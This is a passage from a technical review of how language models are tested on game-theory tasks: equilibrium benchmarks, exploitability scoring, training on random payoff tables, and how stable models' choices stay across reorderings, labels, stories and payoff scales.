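This matters because, in the benchmark's template for linked games, the model is asked for the "most possible choice combination(s)" and told to answer with nothing when all combinations are equally possible. In this game they are far from equally likely, so a model that computed the mixed equilibrium and answered with the most likely combination, (A2, B1), would get no credit. The wording also causes trouble in games with two equilibria when one is better for both players, because a sensible forecaster might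 name only the better one and be marked wrong. A tester can avoid both problems by asking for "all pure-strategy equilibria, or none". Testing whether a model can compute the mixed equilibrium requires a separate question, with payoffs that do more than rank the outcomes.

### The same games as stories

Each of the 144 games also comes in five story versions, which GPT-4o wrote and people reviewed. The stories run from about 200 to 450 words and cover 20 topics, including business, politics and sport. The players may be people, animals, companies or nations. The payoff structure stays the same, so a model that understands the game should score the same.

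GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all did markedly worse on the stories, even with chain of thought. On games with two pure equilibria, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 71% on the plain tables to less than a third of that. On games with no pure equilibrium, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 86% to less than a quarter of that. Claude's accuracy also varied widely between sets of stories, so a test with only one story per game could have produced a much higher or lower score.

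Some of the loss may come from the stories and not the models. In the sample that Wang and colleagues print, Sarah owns a small coffee shop and Mark a large chain, and the game is meant to be a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff table gives Sarah her worst outcome when she keeps her prices steady and Mark stays out of her area, but the list of her preferences ranks that outcome second best. If the table is right, Sarah should lower her prices whatever Mark does, but if the list is right, she keeps them steady in equilibrium. The narrative follows the table and prints the ranks in brackets, so a careful reader can still reach the intended answer, but the human reviewers missed the contradiction. Anyone who builds story items should have a second person, or a program, reconstruct the payoff table from the finished text and solve the game again. Later experiments on framing keep the table visible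 and change only the words around it, which makes a drop in performance easier to interpret.

### Several games at once

To make the test harder, Wang and colleagues combined story games in three ways. In the sequential form, the model solves 3, 5 or 10 games one after another, with the earlier ones still in view. In the parallel form, it gets them all at once and scores only if every answer is right. The nested form links two games, and the outcome of the first can prevent a player from taking an action in the second, more important game.

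| Model | Sequential | Parallel | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 66.6% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 35.0% | 70.0% |

o1-mini was an early OpenAI reasoning model. These figures look like a steep decline, but requiring every answer to be right produces one by itself. A model that solved each game with probability 0.93, independently of the others, would get all of 3, 5 and 10 games right about 80%, 70% and 48% of the time. That averages 66%, almost exactly o1-mini's sequential score. By the same calculation, a model that was right 80% of the time per game would average only 32%, and GPT-4o got 50%. The sequential scores therefore give no sign that a string of games is harder than its parts. To show that, a tester would have to compare the combined score with the product of the scores on the single games.

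The nested form adds a new requirement, since a player may have to accept a worse result in the earlier game to keep an option open in the later one. This form comes closest to what deterrence requires, because a government also weighs what a commitment will prevent it from doing. Wang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the restriction changed the equilibria of the earlier game, so a model that solved that game in isolation would fail. But they ran each configuration only 20 times. With 14 right out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, a range too wide to rank the two models.

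### What a near-perfect score leaves to measure

Finding the pure equilibria of a two-by-two table takes four comparisons, two for each player. Qwen3-32B, which is small enough to run on a single powerful computer, made 5 mistakes in 576 runs with the direct prompt and 7 with chain of thought. The plain items are of little use for ranking reasoning models released in mid-2025 or later, since a gap of one percentage point is about six runs.

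Memorization could have helped a little, since the game theorists Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer catalogued the games in 1966 and the benchmark came out before Qwen3. Wang and colleagues measured how predictable their items were to three open models and found nothing unusual, but conceded that they couldn't rule out subtle contamination. Their check can detect whether a model has seen the wording, but not whether it has learned the solutions. Using new tables with random payoffs addresses memorized solutions more directly.

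The plain items can still screen small models and models that answer without reasoning. They can also serve as a control if the tester runs both the table and the story built on it. If a model solves the table but fails the story, the problem lies in reading the story or in the story itself.

Nobody appears to have published a TMGBench score for a model released in 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from Ferraz and colleagues, who gave all 144 games to four open models in a different task. Each model chose an action for one player, and the researchers then paired its choices for the two seats. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI reasoning model, played close to equilibrium in games where at least one player had a dominant strategy. In the 18 games with two pure equilibria, where each player has to guess which equilibrium the other expects, its paired choices formed an equilibrium only 44–56% of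 the time. That is similar to the rate for people (47–53%) and no better than random choice (50%). The rate for the three models without built-in reasoning was 17–33%.

Some newer tests no longer treat the equilibrium as the best possible result. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that the other players were running the same model, and compared their joint results with the Nash equilibrium. In two-player games with two to ten actions each, two frontier models consistently did better than the equilibrium, while most open models made only partial gains. A high score may reflect a model's willingness to cooperate with copies of itself as much as its skill at solving games. Using larger games is another way to make the tests hard again. In *GENSTRAT*, which includes models from September 2026, models score near the maximum on the easy games, but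 their scores still differ on the hard ones.

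## Testing whether a model can compute mixed strategies for unseen payoff tables

TMGBench counts an empty list as the right answer for games with no pure equilibrium, so it never tests whether a model can find their mixed one. A tester can test this by having a program draw the payoffs at random and asking the model for both players' probabilities. The model can't recognise a generated game by name or recall a published solution to it. The test needs a graded score because, when the exact probability is 3/7, answering 0.43 is a much smaller mistake than answering 0.9.

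### Scoring a mix by what it gives away

The table below is zero-sum and shows Row's payoffs. Column gets the same numbers with the sign reversed, so Column wants a low result.

| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 3 | −1 |
| **R2** | −2 | 1 |

In every cell, one player would rather switch, so the equilibrium is mixed. If Row plays R1 with probability *p*, Column is indifferent when 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = −*p* + (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 3/7. If Column plays C1 with probability *q*, Row is indifferent when 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = −2*q* + (1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 2/7. Row then averages 1/7 per round, which is the value of the game.

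Now suppose a model answers 50–50 for both players. Row averages 1/4. By switching to R1, Row would get 1, a gain of 3/4. By switching to C2, Column would hold Row to 0, a gain of 1/4. Exploitability is the sum of the two gains, here 1. For any table *A*, with **p** and **q** as the two players' lists of probabilities, the current average cancels out and leaves

exploitability = max (*A***q**) − min (**p**ᵀ*A*),

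which is the most Row could get against Column's mix, minus the least Column could hold Row to against Row's mix.

Doubling the payoffs doubles this number, so scores from different tables need a common scale. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues divide by twice the payoff range. The range here is 3 − (−2) = 5, so if both players play 50–50, the score is 1/10 = 0.10. The paper counts an answer as a success only if it scores below 0.10, so this answer is exactly at the threshold and fails.

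That pass mark is more lenient than it looks. Row's payoff always lies between the smallest and largest entries in the table, so exploitability can't exceed the range. Dividing exploitability by twice the range therefore gives a score between 0 and 0.5, and 0.10 is a fifth of the way to the worst possible score. A model that gets Column's probabilities exactly right passes with any probability for R1 between 0.23 and 0.93, although the correct figure is 0.43. A threshold of 0.01 would narrow this to between 0.41 and 0.48. Testers can show how much the results depend on the threshold by reporting average exploitability alongside the success rate, or by giving success rates at several thresholds.

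The definition also varies. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages the two players' gains instead of summing them, which would give the coin-flip answer a score of 0.5 before any scaling. Computer scientists who study approximate equilibria often rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and use the larger gain, as Li and Li (2026) do in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. By that measure, the same answer scores 0.15.

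Comparing a model's probabilities directly with a solver's can penalize correct answers, because a game can have many equilibria. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) includes a small table in which Row's equilibrium strategies form a line segment. A solver would return just one point on it, so a model that gave another point would lose marks despite being equally right. Exploitability gives every point on the segment a perfect score. It is also stable under small changes to the payoffs. Nie and colleagues prove that if every payoff changes by at most some amount, the exploitability of a fixed answer, before scaling, changes by at most twice that amount. A solver's answer, by contrast, can jump from an even mix to a pure strategy after a tiny change in the payoffs.

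### An untuned model against simple rules

Nie and colleagues generated square payoff tables with whole numbers from −9 to 9 and tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 50 games of each size. The model had to reply with a data object listing both players' probabilities. It answered each game four times at a temperature of 0.7, and the game counted as a success if at least one answer passed. The table gives success rates in percent, including those of two versions that the researchers later trained.

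| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, best of four | 34 | 18 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Untuned with three solved examples, best of four | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Equal probabilities | 18 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Safest single action | 72 | 74 | 38 | 28 | 28 | 10 |
| Trained on solutions, best of four | 100 | 97 | 78 | 61 | 50 | 32 |
| Trained on solutions, first answer | 100 | 84 | 49 | 33 | 23 | 12 |
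| Trained on exploitability, best of four | 85 | 66 | 50 | 37 | 29 | 18 |
| Trained on exploitability, first answer | 77 | 50 | 31 | 21 | 11 | 7 |

The "safest single action" rule, also known as maximin, has each player pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It never mixes actions, yet it solved more than twice as many 2×2 games as the untuned model, partly because two thirds of random 2×2 tables without ties have a pure equilibrium, which this rule always finds. The remaining third require a mix. The untuned model's 34% therefore doesn't measure how often it worked out a mix, and the model must have failed many games that have a pure solution.

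Only 30% of 3×3 tables without ties have a pure equilibrium, but the rule passed on 74%, so pure answers must have met the threshold in many games where the only equilibrium is mixed. Without the row for this baseline, a reader could easily take a score of 60% or 70% as evidence that a model can compute mixed strategies.

Taking the best of four answers also raises the scores. A model whose answers each succeeded 10% of the time, independently, would score 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. A user couldn't pick the best answer without having a way to measure exploitability. The untuned model's first answers solved none of the 5×5 or 7×7 games. Giving every action equal probability solved 4% at those sizes, but with 50 games per size, that is a difference of only two games.

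Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut the success rate on 2×2 tables from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the examples made the model match templates instead of calculating. This is plausible, but they could test it by checking whether the failed answers reuse probabilities from the examples.

The required format leaves no room for written steps. TMGBench showed that this alone can lower a model's score by dozens of percentage points, even on pure equilibria. The larger Qwen3-32B returned a valid object only 8% of the time and averaged 1% success, which Nie and colleagues rightly decline to treat as a test of its reasoning. Their table gives no valid-output rate for the untuned 9B model, so it doesn't show how many of that model's failures were bad strategies and how many were unreadable replies.

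### Training on small games

Nie and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the calculation by training the 9B model on only 2×2 and 3×3 tables and evaluating it on larger ones. In one method, supervised training, the data paired each table with an equilibrium found by a solver. In the other, which they call VERGE, the model proposed strategies for both players without being shown a solution and received a reward that rose as exploitability fell.

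Supervised training raised success on 5×5 games from 2% to 61%, and the result was similar for Meta's Llama-3-8B. The reward method averaged 37%, but its three training runs ended at 58%, 40% and 14%, so a single run would have been weak evidence of how well the method works.

The trained models do less well when compared with a rule that picks the safest single action. The rule gives only one answer, so it should be compared with the models' first answers. On 5×5 games, the model with supervised training succeeded 33% of the time, against 28% for the rule. On 6×6 games, it succeeded 23% of the time, against 28% for the rule. The reward-trained model beat the rule only on 2×2 games. Both models had learned something that carried over to larger tables, but their first answers seldom succeeded much more often than the rule did.

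The researchers also checked whether the trained model's answers were consistent with the symmetries of a game. Shuffling rows and columns should only shuffle the answer, and adding a constant to every payoff should leave it unchanged. These changes moved the average score by between 0.02 and 0.05. The researchers describe this as near zero, which seems generous because a perfect answer and a failure differ by only 0.10.

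A model can get better at matrix games by training on a different game. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on familiar matrix games with altered payoffs, which raised its score on that task from 40 to 64. Training on tic-tac-toe alone raised the score to 57, while training on mathematics problems left it at 39. To tell whether a gain comes from learning about matrix games in particular, a tester needs a control model trained on another game with a similar answer format.

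### The failure near 12×12

The trained models did much worse on larger tables, succeeding on 0% to 7% of ordinary random 12×12 games, depending on the run. Nie and colleagues first tested whether longer prompts caused the drop. They padded 3×3 games with irrelevant text until the prompts were as long as those for 12×12 games, and success stayed at 83%.

The researchers then enlarged 3×3 games by adding rows that were worse for Row than anything in the original table, and columns that were worse for Column whenever Row stuck to its original actions. A rational player never uses these dominated actions, so the equilibrium stays the same. The model with supervised training solved 95% of the 12×12 games built this way and 97% of the 20×20 ones. When the researchers surrounded the same 3×3 block with random payoffs instead, it solved only 6% of the 12×12 games. The untuned model solved no 12×12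 games of either kind.

They conclude that the trained models recognise dominated actions, and that having to give a larger answer isn't enough to explain the failure. The first conclusion has weaker support, because a model could produce the same results by solving only the top-left 3×3 block and giving every other action zero probability. If the original block stays in that corner, this shortcut would do well with dominated padding. It would do badly with random padding, because the block's solution is usually no longer an equilibrium there. Scattering the original rows and columns through the larger table would distinguish the shortcut from real dominance reasoning.

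Padding also makes the test easier to pass if the researchers divided by the range of the enlarged table. Suppose a tester adds a row of −3s and a column of 4s to the worked example. The range grows from 5 to 7, so 50–50 play on the original actions now scores 1/14, or about 0.07, and passes. A fair comparison would divide by the range of the original table.

Formatting problems caused some, but not all, of the failures on large games. Training on tables from 3×3 to 5×5 raised success on 7×7 games to 62%, but the model produced no readable answers at 12×12. After it was trained to write out its working first, 93% of its 12×12 answers were readable, but it succeeded on only 4% of the games. Sinishaw and colleagues avoided the formatting problem, even in their ten-action games, by using software to enforce the structure of the reply.

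Larger payoff tables can make a test easier. When Nie and colleagues drew payoffs from a bell curve, choosing every action with equal probability passed in 33% of 8×8 games, 63% of 12×12 games and all 20×20 games. With many columns, every row has nearly the same average payoff, so an opponent can gain little against an equal mix. The payoff range also widens with table size, because more draws from a bell curve produce more extreme values. When payoffs were whole numbers from a fixed range, the same strategy passed in only 10% of 20×20 games. Testers should therefore rerun trivial baselines for every table size and every way of drawing payoffs.

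### Is success on named games just recall?

Nie and colleagues argue that models recall the solutions to famous games but fail when they have to calculate. They say the untuned model has perfect accuracy on textbook games, but none of their results tables includes that test. Even if the claim is right, textbook games are mostly two-by-two, many have pure equilibria, and some are general-sum, whereas the generated games are zero-sum and often need precise probabilities. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from the generated games being harder rather than from their lack of familiar names.

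A cleaner test keeps a familiar game's name but changes its payoffs, so that recalling the standard solution and calculating the new one give different answers. Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, did this with Mistral v0.3, a small open model. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and both should mix heads and tails evenly. The model could state that solution. Silva then raised the first player's prize for two heads from 1 to 7, which means the second player should choose heads only one time in five. Playing second, the model still mixed evenly. This fits well with the model recalling the standard solution, although the evidence for each altered game is a single printed reply from an old model.

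The reverse test keeps a game's payoffs but removes the words that identify it. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that models still cooperated when the name of the prisoner's dilemma was deleted, but not when "Cooperate" and "Defect" were replaced with neutral labels. They also had four models play 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. The frequencies of the models' moves came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B. This measure is the distance between probabilities, so it can miss predictable play. In some runs of matching pennies, the players alternated between the two moves and matched the equilibrium frequencies exactly, yet one of them won every round.

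*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) develops the recall account into a theory. According to this theory, a model retrieves and recombines what it has read when a game is familiar, and computes only when the game is unfamiliar. The theory also predicts that models' errors in unfamiliar games will follow different patterns from human ones. Ferraz and colleagues offer some evidence against this prediction. On the 144 two-by-two games, three models without built-in reasoning chose the standard action less often as the games grew more complex, with correlations of about −0.4, almost the same as for people (−0.44). Similar correlations don't prove similar errors, but a steady decline with complexity looks more like limited calculation than retrieval. The correlation was much weaker for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B (−0.18).

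Models also seem to compute more than their answers show. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) gave three open models random zero-sum 2×2 tables. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical formula, to predict the mixed equilibrium from each model's internal activity. The probe's predictions were closer to the true equilibrium than the models' stated answers were. An equally simple formula applied directly to the payoffs did little better than chance, so the models must have done some of the calculation. However, the probe learned from solved games and may have completed steps that the models never took.

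Current reasoning models seem to do more than recall known solutions, at least for the smallest games. The models that found the right mixed strategy for Foster were playing an altered version of matching pennies, with neutral labels and one enlarged prize. In *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a Grok model also derived the correct mixed strategy for a table with entries 5, 6, 7 and 4, though this is only one example. Both games had just two actions per player. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that models that are better at naming the type of game are also better at finding its equilibrium. Recognizing the game may lead models to the solution, or stronger models may simply be better at both tasks.

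There seems to be no published score for a frontier reasoning model on random tables of 5×5 or larger. The 2% score for Qwen3.5-9B doesn't show how a frontier model would do, because Qwen3.5-9B is small and had no room to write out its steps.

### What changes when the model can run code

A computer can solve any zero-sum table by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. For the worked example, the program chooses *p* to make *v* as large as possible, subject to

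- 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) ≥ *v*
- −*p* + (1 − *p*) ≥ *v*
- 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1

The solution is *p* = 3/7 and *v* = 1/7. A 12×12 table only adds variables and constraints. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* used the free solver HiGHS on random games with 25 or 50 actions per player, on an ordinary Mac. Answer keys therefore take little computing power to produce, but the choice of software matters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several programs on random 6×6 tables. One, Nashpy, took 0.0016 seconds per game but failed on some degenerate tables, in which ties among payoffs can stall the method.

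General-sum games are harder to solve. Li and Li explain that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can do it quickly for every large table. Small tables are still manageable, and Sinishaw and colleagues found pure equilibria by checking every cell and mixed ones with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic method for two-player games. When ties stalled the algorithm, they changed the payoffs slightly while solving.

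A model that can run code could call such a solver, but it won't necessarily do so. When Silva asked Mistral for its choice in Python, it wrote a line that picked heads or tails at random. This corrected its play in ordinary matching pennies, where it had chosen heads 78% of the time without code. It wrote essentially the same line for the game with altered prizes, where an even split was wrong, so the code randomised the choice without calculating the right probabilities.

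Foster separated choosing probabilities from sampling from them by giving six models from 2026 a random number generator but no solver. When the prompt stated the probabilities to use, the generator cut the average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. When the models had to choose their own mix in the game, some stopped using the generator. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of decisions when the equilibrium was an even split, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. Without the generator, all six models chose the row with the larger prize at least 95% of the time when that prize was eight times the base amount. The equilibrium probability of choosing that row was still one half, because it depends on the opponent's payoffs. People in the original experiment made the same mistake 96% of the time. Even when the models had the generator, an opponent who had studied their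 choices could earn 4–14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of them. Foster found no reliable gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

Current coding systems can do far more than call a solver. Li and Li used OpenAI's Codex to design a new algorithm for approximate equilibria in two-player games, and Codex also developed the proof of its guarantee. The algorithm limits what each player could gain by switching strategies to about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about a third for the best previous guarantee. Codex worked with two specialists and used existing building blocks, so this isn't a benchmark score, but it makes it hard to believe that these systems are generally unable to reason about equilibria.

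A tester should therefore run random tables both with and without code and publish the scores separately. The score without code measures how reliably a model carries out a long calculation. A capable model that can use code should be able to solve almost any table, and the harder task is turning a situation into the right table. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) tests that step by having a language model translate a written description of a game into code for Gambit, a program that then computes the equilibria.

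## Testing whether choices stay the same when the same game is described differently

A model's answer can depend on how the prompt describes the game. Models that could solve games presented as tables scored lower on TMGBench's story versions of the same games, and some models stopped cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma when it was given neutral labels. A consistent model gives the same strategic answer when the same game is repeated, relabelled, rescaled or retold. To measure consistency, a tester has to know which changes should make no difference and how much answers vary by chance alone.

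### Which changes should matter

| Change to the prompt | What should happen if only the payoffs matter |
|---|---|
| List the rows or columns in another order | Same choice |
| Rename the actions | Same choice under its new name |
| Swap the players' seats | Each choice moves with its seat |
| Add one number to all of a player's payoffs | Same choice |
| Multiply all of a player's payoffs by one positive number | Same choice |
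| Retell the story and keep the payoffs | Same choice |
| Multiply all payoffs by a negative number | Best and worst outcomes trade places, so the choice may change |
| Exchange two of a player's payoffs | Best responses may change |

Adding the same number to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which choice is best, because every expected payoff changes in the same way. Suppose all of Row's payoffs in Chicken are multiplied by 10 and then increased by 7. If Column yields with probability *p*, Row now expects 17 + 20*p* from yielding and 7 + 50*p* from holding. The two are still equal at *p* = 1/3.

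Testers need the last two rows of the table as controls because a program that picks at random passes all the other tests. Its choices are equally random in every version.

Some sensitivity to wording is reasonable. Schelling pointed out that people with no other way to coordinate settle on whatever stands out, so in a game with two equilibria a player might sensibly favour the first action listed. Games with a dominant strategy are therefore best for this test. Rescaling both players' payoffs together is also safer, because a model that responds to fairness may choose differently if only one player's earnings grow.

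A new cover story is the hardest change to judge because it can change what the players value. Suppose Row, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, values each of Column's points at *w* of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives Row a value of 3 + 3*w* and defecting gives 5, so cooperating is better when *w* exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5*w* and defecting gives 1 + *w*, so cooperating is better when *w* exceeds 1/4. A model that cooperates with a friend and defects against a stranger may therefore be reasoning correctly about two different games. Testers can guard against this by stating in every version that the points already include everything the players care about.

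### A procedure and a worked example

1. Choose a game with a dominant strategy and a control game in which the other action is dominant.
2. Combine the changes instead of making them one at a time. Foster used three pairs of letters, assigned the letters to the actions both ways, and listed the actions in both orders, which makes 12 variants.
3. Put each variant to the model many times, each time in a fresh conversation. Foster collected 40 valid replies per variant from open models and 10 from commercial ones.
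4. Translate every reply back into the underlying action and work out the share choosing it in each variant.
5. Shuffle the variant labels among the replies a few thousand times and count how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one.
6. Repeat the test at a second temperature.

The shuffling matters because chance alone produces a gap between the highest and lowest share, and this gap grows with the number of variants. If a model chose each action half the time regardless of the wording, 12 variants with 40 replies each would still typically show a gap of about 26 percentage points.

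Suppose a model picks action A in 90% of samples when the prompt lists A first and in 50% when it lists A second. The average, 70%, matches neither case. The model also picks the first-listed action 70% of the time, so the results would fit a 50% baseline with a 20-point lean towards A and another 20-point lean towards whichever action is listed first. Another model that picked A 75% of the time in both orders would look worse in a test that listed A first and better in one that listed it second.

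The number of replies determines whether the tester can trust this gap. With 100 replies per order, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 29 to 51 points. With 10 replies per order, the same rates would give 9 against 5, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven even if order had no effect.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, measure gaps by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two actions, this is the difference in the share choosing one of them, here 0.4. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, propose a robustness score from 0 to 1 based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The plain difference is easier to interpret, because the model in the example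 would get a robustness score of 0.85, which seems high given that its choice moves by 40 percentage points.

Testing at a second temperature is worthwhile. Kingston and colleagues had three small open models play five games with hidden information, such as Kuhn poker, against four opponents. At temperature 0, the model's choice never responded to changes in the state of the game in 16 of the 46 combinations they could assess. At temperature 0.2, this happened in only 5 combinations. A tester who used only temperature 0 could mistake an effect of that setting for a fixed policy.

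### Order and labels

*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) reports that the order in which options were listed had a large effect on the choices of models of that time. One of the games tested was the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. The researchers combined two listing orders, two ways of attaching the payoffs to the labels A and B, and four combinations of stated player preferences into 16 prompts, and ran each prompt 100 times. Each label stood for cooperation in half the prompts, so a model that ignored order would have picked A equally often in both orders. The table gives the percentage of Stag Hunt runs in which models chose A.

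| Model | Answer only, A first | Answer only, A second | Chain of thought, A first | Chain of thought, A second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 53.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 25.5 | 45.6 | 36.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 73.9 | 26.9 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.9 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

GPT-3.5 tended to choose the first action and GPT-4o the second. Llama-3-8B tended to choose the first when it answered immediately and the second when it wrote out its reasoning. Chain of thought reduced the gap for all four models without eliminating it for any.

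Herr and colleagues also report a "payoff bias" and a "behavioural bias". To test for these, they checked whether a model's choice of label changed with the payoffs attached to the labels, or with an instruction to value common gain over personal gain. A perfect player's choice would change with both, so a significant result doesn't show a bias. Their accuracy figures are more informative. Accuracy fell by 16 to 34 points, depending on the model and game, when the set-up conflicted with a model's leanings. Some gap is inevitable, since a model that leans towards B is right more often when B is right.

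A model's choices can match people's only because of how the actions are labeled. In a game like the Stag Hunt, both people and GPT-4o mostly chose B, the cooperative action. When the researchers made B the selfish action, GPT-4o still mostly chose B.

The same problem occurs in models from 2026. In Foster's matching game, Row should play Top half the time. In the version with a $100 base prize and a $400 top prize, Gemma 4 with reasoning switched off chose Top in every reply when the prompt listed it first and in none when the prompt listed it second. Its average was exactly 50%, the equilibrium figure, but an opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted every move.

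With reasoning on, the order of the actions mattered mainly when the payoffs favoured neither one. When Row's prizes were symmetric, Gemma 4 took the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360. This is a harmless way to break a tie in a single round. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model, also took the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies as Column, including in games where Row's prizes were unequal. Column's prizes favour neither action, so this would make sense if the model considered only its own prizes.

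An apparent order effect may be a preference for a particular letter. In Foster's tests without reasoning, Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Sobotka and colleagues reran their repeated games with the order of the actions switched, and then described the bias they had found as a preference for a letter rather than for the first option. Reordering also pointed to a label preference in most of Kingston and colleagues' games. Shuffling the order while always using the labels A and B therefore isn't enough to control for label preference.

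### The same payoffs in a different story

Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, combined four games with five settings: a summit between heads of state, a business meeting, an environmental negotiation, a talk between teammates and a chat between friends. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times on each of three models. All four games used the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2 in different positions. In one of them, Harmony, cooperation is the dominant strategy.

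Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read the cooperation rates for two of the settings off the published charts, so the percentages below are approximate.

| Game | GPT-3.5, business | GPT-3.5, friends | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends | LLaMa-2, business | LLaMa-2, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 | 32 | 0 | 99 | 3 | 91 |
| Chicken | 13 | 34 | 0 | 99 | 14 | 93 |
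| Stag Hunt | 17 | 34 | 82 | 100 | 57 | 100 |
| Harmony | 19 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 100 |

Two copies of GPT-4 choosing this way in Chicken would crash every time if told they were chief executives, and almost never if told they were friends. Across all five settings, however, Lorè and Heydari found that the game predicted GPT-4's choices better than the setting did. For GPT-3.5, the setting was the better predictor, and LLaMa-2 fell in between. A model that responds mostly to payoffs on average can still change its choices completely in a particular setting.

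Some of this change may be legitimate, because the settings seem to have given the players different goals. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), an earlier version of the study, quotes GPT-4's explanation for cooperating with a friend in the prisoner's dilemma, which includes the phrase "our ultimate goal is to benefit the friendship". But valuing the friend's points as highly as its own wouldn't justify cooperating if it expected the friend to cooperate, because in this version of the game the pair gets 12 points in total when only one player defects and 10 when both cooperate. GPT-4's choice makes sense only if it also dislikes unequal results or values cooperation for its own sake.

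Lorè and Heydari call it discomforting that the models cooperated less in Chicken, a model of nuclear brinkmanship, than in the Stag Hunt. The payoffs alone could explain that difference, because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the Stag Hunt but not of Chicken. GPT-4's cooperation rate within Chicken changed from 0% to 99% depending on how the game was described, which is more worrying for anyone who writes conflict scenarios.

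### The size of the numbers

Changing the payoff scale is a stricter test than changing the story, because theory predicts that it has no effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The payoffs were penalties to minimise, and the researchers multiplied them by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They used five languages and four pairings of "You are cooperative" and "You are selfish", and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games.

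The difference between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rate across the ten scales was 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Qwen3 235B, 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 64 for Grok 4.20, which ranged from 27% to 91%. Shuffling the scale labels 2,000 times almost never produced gaps this large. The five-model average varied by only 15 points, partly because some models moved in opposite directions. The largest changes came at small scales, and going from ordinary to very large numbers had no consistent effect. Foster similarly found that a tenfold increase in the base prize, from $10 to $100 or from $100 to $1,000, moved no model's average by more than 4.4 points.

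The prediction of no effect assumes that only the penalties matter to a player's choice. But the prompt described a criminal interrogation, and a model's choices might also reflect a fixed value on not betraying a partner. That value would matter most when the penalties were tiny, so cooperation should be highest then. Grok did the opposite, mostly defecting at the smallest stakes and cooperating at ordinary ones.

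The effects of the personality instructions were stranger. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger scales this reversed for Claude and Gemini but not for Qwen or Grok. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the way models represent small decimals. Another possibility is that the models sometimes read the penalties as rewards. These are the penalties at the original scale:

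| | Column: Option A | Column: Option B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Option A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Row: Option B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

With penalties, A is the selfish choice and B is the cooperative one. If the same numbers were rewards, B would be the dominant, selfish choice, and both players would do better with A. A selfish model that misread the penalties as rewards would choose B, and the researchers would record cooperation. Asking the models which outcome is best for them would test whether they misread the table.

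Four of the five models were most sensitive to payoff scale in English, but the comparison between languages is weak because the Arabic and Chinese prompts, unlike the others, listed penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward. Comparing scales within one language avoids this problem. The lesson is to write payoffs as ordinary whole numbers, avoid mixing penalties with rewards, and run at least two scales.

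### Consistent and wrong

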